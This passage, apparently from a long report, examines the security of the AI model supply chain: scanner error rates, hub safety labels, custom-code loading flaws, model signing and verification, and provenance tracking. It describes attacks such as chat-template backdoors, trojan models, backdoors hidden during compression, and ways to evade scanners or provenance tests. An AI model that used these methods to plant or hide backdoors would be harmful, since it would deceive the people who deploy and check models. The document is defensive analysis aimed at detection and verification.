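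With those 21 relabelled as harmless, the sandbox made no errors on 334 models. Under the original labels, it missed all 21, or 26% of the attacks. ModelScan had flagged 19 of the 21, so the relabelling raised its false-alarm rate from 6.3% to 12.7%. Both definitions of an attack are defensible. Printing a message hurts nobody, but a customer-service model has no need to print one while loading, and the retailer would probably want to know if it did.

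Researchers have evaded model scanners repeatedly, so results on known attacks probably overstate how well a scanner would do against a determined attacker.

### What the hub's labels mean

Users see only a label next to each file, not these error rates. Hugging Face bases the label on the most severe verdict from any of its scanners. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) tested these labels in an earlier study, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. With Hugging Face's permission, they uploaded seven malicious files and four harmless ones. Six of the malicious files exploited flaws in Keras and Skops, two libraries that load models. The flaws had been public for several weeks before the uploads.

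Hugging Face labelled four of the seven malicious files "unsafe" and two "safe". The seventh never received a final label because it stayed in one scanner's queue. Hugging Face also labelled two of the four harmless files "unsafe".

The two malicious files that passed were in the Skops format, which Hugging Face introduced as a safer alternative to pickle. None of the hub's scanners supported Skops. One returned "not a model", another returned "no issue", and the final label was "safe". A "safe" label can therefore mean that the scanners found nothing wrong or that they could not read the file.

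The two false alarms came from Lambda layers, a legitimate feature of Keras that lets a publisher add custom Python code to a model. JFrog's scanner reported malicious code in both files, although the code did nothing. Taking the most severe verdict meant that one of the real attacks was flagged even though only Protect AI's scanner had caught it, but it also meant that one scanner's error was enough to flag a harmless file.

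Eleven files are too few to estimate an error rate. The test also did not include VirusTotal, whose scans Hugging Face announced in October 2025. But adding another scanner does not help with a format that none of the scanners can read, unless Hugging Face also changes what it tells users about such files.

Reassuring words seem to affect people's judgement. The same researchers surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub such as Hugging Face. Respondents also saw two nearly identical pieces of code for loading a Keras model. When the "safe mode" setting was off, 83% worried that the model might run harmful code, compared with only 15% when it was on, even though the researchers had found several ways around the setting. The sample was small and partly recruited through social media, so the exact percentages may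 not hold for model users in general.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, most of a scanner's alerts can be false if malicious files are rare. Suppose a hub has a million files, 100 of them malicious, and a scanner catches all 100. If it also flags 25% of the harmless files, roughly PickleScan's rate, it raises about 250,000 false alarms. At DITTO's rate of 0.7%, it raises about 7,000, so only 100 of some 7,100 alerts, or 1.4%, are real.

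The same calculation works for any scanner. If *p* is the share of files that are malicious, *s* the share of malicious files that the scanner catches, and *f* the share of harmless files that it flags, then the share of alerts that are real is

*p* × *s* ÷ (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

When attacks are rare, *f* matters far more than *s*. For half of the alerts in the example to be real, *f* would have to fall to 0.01%, or one false alarm per 10,000 harmless files.

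People have to review the alerts, and at ten minutes each, 7,100 alerts would take one reviewer about seven months of full-time work, while 250,000 would take more than 20 years. Reviewers with that many alerts are likely to start dismissing them unread, including those that correctly flag harmful code.

The figure of 100 per million is only an illustration, but Digregorio and colleagues measured a rate in their sandbox study. They ran 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025. The sandbox flagged 23 files, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. That is about one file in 3,400, or 295 per million. At that rate, 4% of DITTO's alerts would be real. Düzgün found a much lower rate for GGUF repositories, about one in 45,000, but he was looking for only two tricks.

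Protect AI's count of 51,700 models with issues looks less alarming next to these figures. The count dates from April 2025 and covers 1.41 million repositories, according to the 2025 study by Digregorio and colleagues. If each of those models had its own repository, about one repository in 27 had an issue, over a hundred times the rate of confirmed attacks in the sandbox study.

The sandbox also has a much lower false-alarm rate than the scanners. It raised no false alarms in almost 78,000 files, so its true rate is probably below 0.004%, or 40 per million. At that rate, most of its alerts in the example of a million files would be real. It is less clear how many attacks it missed, because the researchers inspected only the files it flagged.

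Speed also matters at this scale. DITTO would need seven weeks to scan a million files on the researchers' laptop, compared with less than two and a half days for PickleScan. An inspector could run PickleScan first and use DITTO only on the files it flags, which would cut DITTO's running time to about 12 days. But DITTO would then not check malicious files that PickleScan had passed or failed to read.

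### What safer formats leave unchecked

Publishers could avoid much of this trouble by switching from pickle to safetensors, a format that contains no functions for a scanner to judge. But the weights alone do not describe how the model works. That description comes from the loading library, the configuration file or Python code in the same folder, so an inspector has to check those too.

Some loading software turns configuration files, which look like plain data, into working code. Keras and Skops both describe a model in JSON, a text format for storing data, and then build Python objects from the description. The more such a description can express, the more an attacker can do with it. When Digregorio and colleagues reported one of their Keras findings in 2025, Google's security team replied that "models are code".

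Custom Python code in a repository runs only if the user permits it, usually through a setting called trust_remote_code, but it then has all of the user's privileges. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counts the repositories with such code on five hubs and reviews the hubs' documentation as of October 2025.

| Hub | Repositories | Share with custom code | Documented automatic scanning |
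|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 1.7% | Yes |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 3.2% | No |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 4.6% | No |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 100% | No |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 100% | No, but maintainers review each submission |

The percentages for the big hubs are small, but the percentage for Hugging Face alone represents 36,697 repositories, including the one for DeepSeek's R1 model. A hub may scan uploads without documenting it, so the last column shows only what users can count on. None of the five hubs fully isolated custom code while it ran.

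Siddiq and colleagues ran PickleScan, ModelScan and two other scanners on the repositories they had collected. None reported anything in the code that runs during loading. This is weak evidence that the code is safe, because these tools mainly scan model files, not the Python scripts next to them.

Tools that do read Python scripts had the opposite problem and flagged too much. One of them, Bandit, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings concerned a common, low-risk way of checking for errors. A search for malware signatures matched 7% of the repositories, but 83% of those matches were only for a 3D graphics file format. Neither result is evidence of an attack, so the number of malicious scripts in these repositories is still unknown. The fake Privacy Filter in May did contain a malicious script.

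Chat templates get even less scrutiny. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's scans treated them as trusted configuration text and raised no warning about a doctored model. The trojan models of November also relied on altered templates. Reading every template would help with crude cases, such as an instruction to run a program, but other cases are harder to judge. The furniture retailer might legitimately want a template that tells the model to recommend its own sofas, and an instruction to recommend a competitor's would look much the same. An inspector would have to know which version of the template the publisher had approved to tell which instruction belongs there.

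## Signing models, and whether users verify them

A signature can show which version of a file, such as a chat template, the publisher approved. The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes a single signature that covers a whole folder, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model reads).

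### How a publisher signs a model

The signing program starts by computing a hash of every file in the folder. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing a single byte produces a completely different number. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* notes that the program also supports BLAKE2 and can hash a large file in pieces.

The program then writes the hashes into a list called a manifest and signs the list. As *Sentry* explains, Sigstore first computes a short hash of whatever it signs, so the signature for a 16-gigabyte model is no bigger than one for a text file. The signature goes into a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to alter or repackage the model.

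The publisher signs a model with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. OMS lets the publisher choose which keys to use. A company can use certificates it already manages. The hobbyist could make a key on his own computer, but the retailer would then need some other way to find out whose key it was.

Sigstore lets publishers sign models without looking after a key. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which recommends this method as the default, the publisher logs in through a service that verifies an identity, such as an email address or an automated build system. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a key to that identity and is valid just long enough to sign one model. A public log records the signature and the certificate. The publisher uploads both to the hub with proof that they are in the log, so users can still check the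 signature after the certificate has expired.

The log also lets a company watch for models that somebody else has signed in its name. Sigstore says this stops a rogue insider from releasing a model as if the company had signed it. That slightly overstates the protection, because the insider's signature would still verify. The log would record it, but somebody at the company would have to notice the entry, and users might have downloaded the model by then.

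After a download, the user's program checks that the signature on the manifest is valid and that it belongs to the identity the user expected. It then recomputes the hash of every file and compares it with the hash listed in the manifest.

### One changed byte

Suppose the hobbyist's folder contains three files: the weights, the configuration, and a text file with the shop's greeting, "hello". He signs the folder. Later, someone with access to the hub's storage changes the greeting to "Hello". The retailer downloads the folder and runs the check.

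| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| model.gguf | 7c1e90b2… | 7c1e90b2… | Match |
| config.json | d04f5a17… | d04f5a17… | Match |
| greeting.txt | 2cf24dba… | 185f8db3… | No match |

The hashes for the first two files are made up. Those for the greeting are the first eight characters of the real 64-character SHA-256 values. The capital letter changed only one bit, but the two hashes look unrelated. The check fails for the whole folder, even though the weights are intact.

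If the intruder put the new hash into the manifest to hide the change, the hobbyist's signature would no longer match the manifest. Finding a different greeting with the original hash would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, more than any computer could make.

It would be much easier for the intruder to sign the altered folder himself, which would produce a valid signature under his own identity. Sigstore's checking command therefore requires the user to state which identity should have signed the model and which login service should have verified that identity. If the retailer copies the identity from the page where it downloaded the model, the altered model will pass the check if the intruder has also edited that page.

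### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves who approved the files, but it doesn't prove that they are safe. Whoever published the fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter in May could have signed the malicious folder under the account that uploaded it, and every download would have passed verification. A user could have caught the fake only by learning from somewhere other than the repository which identity OpenAI signs with.

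A signature also does not cover anything that happened before the publisher signed. Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and verifying it at every later step, but says the protection depends on the training systems being trustworthy. If someone has tampered with the training data, the publisher will sign the resulting model without knowing anything is wrong.

OpenSSF recommends checking signatures when a publisher uploads a model, when a company deploys it, and when someone builds another model from it. In the furniture retailer's case, the freelancer would check the developer's signature before training her adapter, and the hobbyist would check the developer's and the freelancer's signatures before merging. Each would then sign the new files, but the hobbyist's signature would look the same whether or not he had made those checks.

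Once a hobbyist compresses a model, the developer's signature no longer helps a retailer check it, because the hashes of the relevant files have changed. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* points out that someone who adds a backdoor during compression can sign the result just as validly as an honest publisher. To connect the compressed file to the signed original, a checker has to repeat the compression and compare the hashes.

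The same study tried this on four popular repositories that disclosed their inputs. Using only the model cards, the researchers could not reproduce any of the files in the most common four-bit format. After adding two missing details, a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact compression recipe for each part of the network, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. The method can therefore work if publishers record a little more than they do now, but it can only show that the publisher compressed the model honestly, not that the original model is free of backdoors.

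OMS can also cover the chat template and other files that publishers often leave unsigned. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* describes an attack that uses such files. The attack would fail if the publisher signed the whole release and the user verified it each time the model ran.

An old signature also stays valid. If the hobbyist finds a dangerous template, corrects it and signs the new folder, anyone who has the old folder can pass it on, and its old signature will still verify. A user who wants the corrected version has to specify the version as well as the signer.

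### Which hubs support signing

Since March 2025, Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The company says this made NGC the first major model hub to offer signatures. Signed models have a badge on their page, and customers can check the signatures with the free OMS tool.

To run the check, a customer downloads the model, its signature and Nvidia's public certificate, all from Nvidia. An intruder who controlled Nvidia's servers could replace all three, so a cautious customer would keep an earlier copy of the certificate or confirm it another way. Nvidia signs each model just before publication, so the signature cannot reveal tampering during training or packaging. For Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the models with a badge, the signature shows that Nvidia published the files, but customers have to trust Nvidia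 that they match what Meta released.

Google's model hub, Kaggle, has tried signing models automatically. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle account as the identity. Publishers upload as usual, and Kaggle verifies the signature and shows users the result. *Case Study* calls this an experiment but also lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS, so it is unclear how many Kaggle models are now signed.

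Automatic signing is convenient but requires more trust in the hub. Anyone who steals a publisher's password can upload a model with a valid signature. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) write in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* that when a registry signs for publishers, users cannot detect changes made while the registry was handling the files. An intruder like the one who broke into Hugging Face in July might be able to alter a model before the hub signed it.

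Hugging Face supports an older kind of signature that covers a commit, which is one recorded change to a repository. The publisher signs the commit with a personal key, and Hugging Face displays a verification tag. One repository can contain both signed and unsigned commits, so a tag on the latest commit doesn't show that the publisher approved everything in the repository. Hugging Face also doesn't share the publishers' public keys and refused when Schorlemmer and colleagues asked for them, so users mostly have to trust the tag.

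Publishers can still upload an OMS signature to Hugging Face along with the model, and users can verify it themselves. It is less clear whether the hub will verify signatures for them. Sigstore's announcement mentioned Hugging Face as a hub that could build in the checks, but OpenSSF's case study names only NGC and Kaggle as having done so.

Hugging Face's *Changelog* lists no signing feature between late May and the end of June 2026. A related feature from 8 June lets automated build systems publish models without a stored access token, because the hub recognises the system that is uploading. This removes a credential that could be stolen, but it gives people who download the model nothing to verify.

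### How many publishers sign

The available counts of signing on Hugging Face are old and cover only signed commits. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21%. Only two verified organisations had any.

In a larger count, Schorlemmer and colleagues examined individual commits in repositories with at least five commits. In 2023, about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits were signed, and Hugging Face marked only 296 of those as valid. Nobody seems to have published a newer count, and neither study covers OMS, so the share of Hugging Face models with a usable signature today is unknown.

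The same researchers compared Hugging Face with three registries for ordinary software.

| Registry | What it hosts | Policy on signing | Signed in 2023 | Valid signatures among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java packages | Required since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run) | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% |
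| PyPI | Python packages | De-emphasised in 2018, withdrawn in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | AI models | No stated policy | 0.06% | 23.9% |

Maven's signing requirement appears to explain the difference. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no clear change in signing after two well-publicized attacks, the SolarWinds supply-chain attack of 2020 and a 2019 break-in at Docker Hub itself. But the signing rate on PyPI fell when the registry removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing. Although the registries serve different kinds of programmers, and the comparison doesn't prove that a requirement would work equally well for models, a gap between 97% and 1% is hard to explain by differences among users alone.

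Much of the problem also seems to be getting publishers to sign for the first time. On the three registries that don't require signing, publishers who had signed a package once were about 40 times as likely to sign later versions of it as those who hadn't.

Requiring signatures doesn't guarantee good ones, as Maven's 72.9% shows. More than 99% of the signature failures on Maven and PyPI in 2023 involved public keys, usually because the key had expired, had been revoked or could not be found. Docker Hub's signing tool managed the keys itself and produced no invalid signatures. Sigstore's short-lived certificates should avoid most of these problems too, because the publisher has no key to renew or lose.

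High signing rates can also be misleading. Mockus (2026), in *Claimed or Attested?*, examined 5.87 billion commits from public software projects and found signatures on 17.59% of them, a far higher share than on Hugging Face. But half of all authors had only a platform's signature on their work, such as the one GitHub adds to changes people make through its website. Only 0.74% of authors had signed anything with a personal key. If Hugging Face began signing every upload, its rate would rise to nearly 100%, but users would learn little more than which account had uploaded each model.

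### Whether users check

A signature protects only the people who verify it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, a study from October 2026, gives evidence of how developers treat the models they download. It searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 models that Protect AI's scanner had flagged, and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in 21,313 places across 5,040 projects.

The most frequently mentioned model, with 976 of those places, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. Among models that people use for real work, the most mentioned is one that judges whether a text is positive or negative. It has more than 655,000 downloads, and its name appears in 449 projects and 82 applications on Hugging Face. Publishers had also built 419 other models on flagged models, and the scanner had flagged 43 of those too.

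Many of the scanners' flags are false alarms, and a model's name can appear in code that never loads it, so these figures do not show that thousands of projects are running malware. But a flag is a good reason to check a model before loading it, so these projects are a reasonable place to look for such checks.

The researchers analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 of the projects, leaving out test code. They traced how each model's name moved through the program to the function that downloaded or loaded it, then used a search algorithm to find recurring patterns. The search produced 809 patterns, which they reduced to 195. None included a hash comparison, a signature check or any attempt to clean the file. Some programs tested a condition before loading a model, but only to choose between models or to see whether a copy was already on the disk.

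The search kept only the 50 most common patterns for each software library, so it would have missed a check that only a handful of developers had written. A company might also verify models before copying them to an internal server, which would leave no trace in the code. And developers who use flagged models may be less careful than others. The study therefore shows that checking is not common among these developers, but not what share of all users verify their models.

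The study also examined whether developers used the safety settings in loading software. Of the 554 places it found where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that matched the scanner's warning, it classified 553 as unprotected. In 272 of these, the loading function had no suitable safeguard. In another 261, the developer had disabled a safeguard or not enabled it.

The figure of 553 is probably too high. The researchers counted programs that call PyTorch's loading function without explicitly turning on its restricted mode, which recent versions use by default. Some of these programs would be safe with an up-to-date version of PyTorch. Another 48 places in the code explicitly allowed the repository to run its own code, and a safer default would not override that setting.

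Developers get more help checking ordinary software packages than checking models. Many package managers record the hash of each package and refuse to install a different file under the same name, and audit tools warn developers about packages with known flaws. According to the study, model libraries have no equivalent. Some also skip checks they could make. Hugging Face's library for downloading datasets, for instance, can compare files with their recorded checksums but by default skips this to save time.

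Companies that run models on many servers have a similar gap in verification. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes KServe, a widely used open-source system for this purpose. Each time it starts a new copy of a model, KServe usually downloads the files from a hub or online storage and loads them without verifying anything. Even if a company strictly forbids running unsigned software, its systems enforce that rule before the download begins, so they never check the model.

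### Checking one version and loading another

A check also doesn't help if the software then loads something other than what was checked. This happened in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running models that generate images, video and audio. In July 2026, the security company Zafran disclosed three high-severity flaws in the library that let a repository run its own code even if the user had not allowed it through the trust_remote_code setting. Diffusers had more than 8.1 million downloads that month, The Hacker News reports.

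Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* explains that the bugs all involved the Diffusers library fetching a model in two separate requests to the hub. The library checked for custom code after the first request but loaded the model after the second without checking again.

One of the flaws let an attacker change the repository between the two requests. The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds in Zafran's tests, and the attack worked only if the user had no earlier copy of the model. An attacker aiming at one user would usually miss. But the owner of a popular repository could briefly publish a harmful version and then restore the original, which would affect whoever was downloading at the time. Someone inspecting the current files a minute later would find nothing wrong.

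The other flaws, which did not depend on timing, let the loader find custom code that the check had missed. One did so even when the user loaded the model from a folder on their own disk.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws on 1 May by moving the check to the step that loads the code. Zafran published its findings almost three months later. It also found a similar flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for language models, and says Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged it.

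Users can protect themselves against some of these changes by pinning a version. A program that requests a model only by name receives the current version. Each version also has a commit hash, a long identifier unique to that version. If the retailer's program specifies the hash, both requests should return the same files, even if the repository changes between them. This should defeat the attack that relied on timing, but it would not have stopped the others, because the pinned version could itself contain code that the check missed.

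Pinning also protects against slower changes. A user who had pinned the first version of one of Mir2k's trojan models would not have received the later template with instructions to run the trojan. If a thief took over a respected laboratory's account and replaced a model, customers who had pinned the old version would keep it.

A pinned version can be harmful from the start, and it doesn't receive the publisher's later fixes. The retailer would have to inspect each version before pinning it, including every update. Hugging Face's documentation advises users to pin a commit hash, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, but the loading software doesn't require it.

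Pinning works best together with signing. The retailer can use a signature to check who approved a version before adopting it. Its servers can then use a stored hash of the approved files to reject everything else, including older versions with valid signatures. The servers have to recompute the hash from the files they receive, because otherwise the retailer is relying on the hub to send the right ones.

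Kliukovkin found that hashing a model while it downloads adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas reading all the files again afterwards adds up to 53%. Another program on the same server could still alter the files after the check, so the company also has to control what else can write to that disk.

Companies may end up with fixed versions for reasons unrelated to security, such as speed. Kliukovkin also tested models packaged as container images, which servers can store and identify by hash. A server that already had a copy of a 140-gigabyte model could start serving it in 11.7 seconds, versus 40.7 minutes if it had to download the files from online storage. The first download took up to twice as long as an ordinary one, but a company that often starts new copies would save a lot of time.

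Most KServe users still load models as ordinary files. For these users, Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe check each download's OMS signature and compare its hash with a stored one, refusing to start the model if the hashes differ. The proposal was still under review in July 2026.

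## Recording where a model came from

A signature can show that the hobbyist approved the file the retailer downloaded, but not which models he made it from. Evidence of a model's origins comes from publishers' declarations, signed records made by the systems that build models, and inspectors' comparisons of one model with another. Declarations are the most common and the easiest to fake.

### What publishers declare

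On Hugging Face, a publisher names a model's parent in the base_model field at the top of the model card. Repository tags can also give the type of change, such as fine-tuning, merging or quantization. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that the field is optional and that Hugging Face doesn't verify it. They cite an earlier study that found no documented parent for more than 60% of the hub's models. Some of those models were trained from scratch and have no parent, so the share whose parent is missing from the record must be lower.

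The hobbyist could name both the developer's model and the freelancer's adapter, or leave the field blank. He could also name only the developer's model, which would be true but incomplete. The retailer would then have no sign that a third person had worked on the model.

An AI bill of materials puts such declarations into a standard format that a computer can read. It lists details such as the model's parent models, datasets and licence. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began as ways to list the parts of ordinary software and have since added fields for AI. If researchers discovered a backdoor in a popular base model, a company with a bill of materials for each of its products could quickly search for those that use that model.

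*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used a free tool to generate CycloneDX documents for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool fills in what it can find in the model's repository and scores the result for completeness. The average score was 54 out of 100, and no model scored above 69. About 73% of the documents included a licence and 39% named a dataset, but only 211 documents had a substantive description.

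The low scores are partly due to the tool itself. Two of its fields were empty in all 97,940 documents, which suggests that it can't fill them from a repository. But even a perfect score would not solve the retailer's problem, because the tool copies what the publisher wrote, and the bill of materials won't include the adapter if the hobbyist didn't mention it.

### How declarations disappear along a chain

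In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how long licences that forbid harmful uses, such as surveillance or weapons development, continue to be declared as people build models from other models. They collected data on 2,142,823 public Hugging Face repositories in October 2025 and extracted 1,033,781 links between a parent model and a model derived from it. A derived model does not automatically carry its parent's licence text, so each publisher along the chain has to repeat it.

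The share of descendants that still show such a restriction falls by half every 1.31 steps. If *h* is the number of steps from the original model, the fitted curve is

*R*(*h*) = 2^(−*h*/1.31)

which gives

- *R*(1) = 2^(−0.76) ≈ 0.59
- *R*(2) = 2^(−1.53) ≈ 0.35
- *R*(3) = 2^(−2.29) ≈ 0.20

The hobbyist's model is two steps from the developer's, with the freelancer's adapter in between. If the developer had forbidden certain uses, there would be about a 35% chance, judging by the curve, that the hobbyist's page would still show those restrictions. If the hobbyist had published the merged model first and the compressed version in a second repository, the chance for the compressed version's page would be about 20%.

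Xu and colleagues also measured the auditable share, the proportion of descendants with enough public evidence to decide whether a restriction applies. This differs from the quantity in the formula, because a model that has dropped the restriction can still be auditable if it has a clear permissive licence and well-documented ancestors. Repeating the restriction doesn't guarantee that a model is auditable either, since another of its ancestors may have no usable licence.

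For this part of the study, the researchers followed 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models. The auditable share was 38% after one step, at times above 50% between two and four steps, 26% after six steps and 9% after seven. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because it is the first at which the share is 20% or less. With a 40% cutoff, the horizon would be the first step.

The true auditable share may be somewhat higher, because the researchers treated a licence as unknown unless it was a recognised permissive licence or restricted harmful use. A model with a clear licence that forbids only commercial use would therefore seem to count as missing evidence.

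The study measured licence restrictions, so applying its results to security is an inference. It seems reasonable, since a parent model's name or a safety test result also reaches the next user only if each publisher passes it on. Security information could disappear more slowly than the licence terms did, because publishers may be more willing to drop an inconvenient restriction than the name of a famous parent. It could also disappear faster, because the researchers could follow only the chains that had left some public trace, and those are probably better documented than the rest.

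Software packages seem to preserve licence terms better than models do. Xu and colleagues studied Python packages that depend, directly or through other packages, on software under the GPL, a licence that requires anyone who distributes a derived program to share it on the same terms. They scored each package's licence from 0 for permissive to 1 for the GPL and similar licences. The average fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. The loss at the first step was about as large as it was for models, but the losses soon levelled off.

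The researchers attribute the difference to the machine-readable list of dependencies that comes with each package. A package with a missing dependency will often fail to run, which gives programmers a practical reason to keep the list accurate. A merged model still runs if its base_model field is empty. The comparison doesn't prove that the lists are the cause, because it measures how strict the licences are rather than whether anyone can determine what they are, and because the two communities also differ in other ways.

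Xu and colleagues then simulated two rules that Hugging Face could adopt for models without a usable licence. The first would give such a model the strictest licence among its ancestors. The second would require every publisher to declare a licence, and Hugging Face would assume a restrictive one if no ancestor had a licence to inherit. The table shows the average number of steps before the auditable share falls to 20%.

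| Share of missing licences the rule reaches | Inheritance only | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | Over 30 | Over 30 |

Inheritance does little at first because many models have no ancestor with a usable licence. Mandatory declaration works better, averaging 19.8 steps, but the result at 75% ranged from eight steps to more than 30, depending on which publishers complied. The simulation also assumes that every declaration settles a model's licence. In practice, a publisher required to fill in a box may choose whatever is quickest, and a dishonest one can lie.

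### Signed records from the build system

The system that makes a model can record the inputs as it uses them, which is better evidence than a description written afterwards. Software engineers already do this under a framework called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). When a build service turns source code into a program, it records hashes of the inputs and the finished program, along with the instructions it followed. SLSA divides such systems into what Kliukovkin calls maturity levels. The lowest level requires only that a record exist, while higher levels require the build service to sign the record and prevent its own users from forging one.

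A record for the freelancer's adapter would list the hashes of the developer's base model, her training examples, the training program and the finished adapter. The hobbyist's record would list the base model and the adapter as inputs and his compressed file as the output. The retailer could then match the hashes back to the developer's model without relying on anyone's model card.

The retailer would still have to trust whoever runs the build systems. If the freelancer trained the adapter on her own computer, she could make that computer sign anything she liked. Erfan and colleagues list several research systems designed to make such records more trustworthy. One, AIBoMGen, creates and signs a bill of materials during training. Others, including Atlas and Laminator, use special hardware that can provide evidence of which program it ran. But even an accurate record gives only a hash of the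 training examples, so it can't rule out the refund trick.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a longer chain of signed records that runs from a model's training data to its individual answers. Sharif submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is one person's draft, not a standard, and the March version was valid only until 2 October 2026.

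The chain has separate records for the training data, the weights, any compression, the deployment and each answer. Each record includes a hash of the one before it, so nobody can alter an early record without breaking the link to the next. For the training data, the developer hashes every document, then hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. The developer can later prove that a particular document was in the collection without revealing the others. The method does not prove that a particular document was absent or that the developer trained on nothing else.

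The compression record identifies the original weights and the conversion program, and gives the amount by which rounding changed each layer. Sharif suggests rejecting files with unusually large changes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* notes that a small, carefully aimed change would pass this check. The paper also notes that a hash identifies the conversion program but doesn't describe it well enough for someone to build an equivalent on another kind of computer.

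The draft has no record for training an adapter or merging one into a base, so it fits the hobbyist's model badly. He could document the compression, but the format has no standard place to name both parents. The problem would be worse if the retailer loaded the freelancer's adapter separately. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that some systems combine models, adapters and prompt templates at runtime. The complete model then never exists as a single file that anyone could hash in advance.

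### Why an inspector can't just repeat the training

The surest way to check a build record is to repeat the build and compare the hashes. This works well for ordinary software. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, come out identical in rebuild tests.

Training a model twice rarely produces identical weights. Training usually involves random starting values and a random order of examples, but a developer can record both. Rounding is harder to control. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If it keeps four digits, 10,000 + 1 rounds back to 10,000, and subtracting 10,000 leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

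Graphics processors split large sums into parts and add them in an order that can depend on the hardware and software, and sometimes changes between runs. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so tiny differences can grow over thousands of steps. Most inspectors also lack the original training data and could not afford to retrain a large model.

Even a much simpler calculation can be hard to repeat exactly. Some compression methods use a table of statistics that the publisher makes by running the finished model on sample text. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* recomputed one of these tables from the same model and text. None of the 186 entries matched exactly, although the typical difference was about 0.005%. Compressing the model with the recomputed table instead of the publisher's changed 141 of the model's 335 arrays of weights.

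An inspector could accept a close match instead of an exact one, but this would leave room for tampering. In the same study's tests on compressed models, someone could change up to about 0.2% of the weights, spread evenly through the file, and the changes would look like ordinary rounding differences. The statistical test did not detect a targeted change.

Merging and compression are fixed calculations, so an inspector with the hobbyist's exact settings and table of statistics would have a fair chance of reproducing his file. The inspector could not check the freelancer's training this way and would have to rely on her record of it.

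### Working out a model's parents from the model itself

A derived model usually resembles its parent closely enough for a statistical test to detect the relationship, even if nobody declared it. The test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) relies on the random start of training. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units in an arbitrary order, so there is no reason to expect the first unit in one model to resemble the first unit in a separately trained model. Fine-tuning changes the units but leaves them in the same places.

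The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the paired units tend to be in the same position. The result is a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would match at least this well by chance. If an inspector calls two models related only when the p-value is below 0.001, about one unrelated pair in a thousand will be a false alarm, as long as the test's assumptions about training hold. Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 models and correctly identified all 69 related pairs.

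Someone can hide a model's origin from this test by shuffling the units, which doesn't affect the model's answers. A second test works despite shuffling because it lines up the units before comparing them. It clearly identified every related pair the researchers tried, including some in which they had retrained whole layers from scratch, but it gives no exact guarantee about false alarms. Neither test shows which of two related models came first, or whether both descend from a third.

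Sometimes an inspector can only send a model questions, for example when a company offers it as an online service. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same random prompts and count how often they choose the same next word or piece of a word. They conclude that one model derives from the other only if the two agree significantly more often than the suspected descendant agrees with any of several unrelated models.

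When run on more than 600 models, the test found 80–90% of the relationships that existed, and 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real. The largest of these models had four billion weights, half as many as the model in the retailer's chat window. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test.

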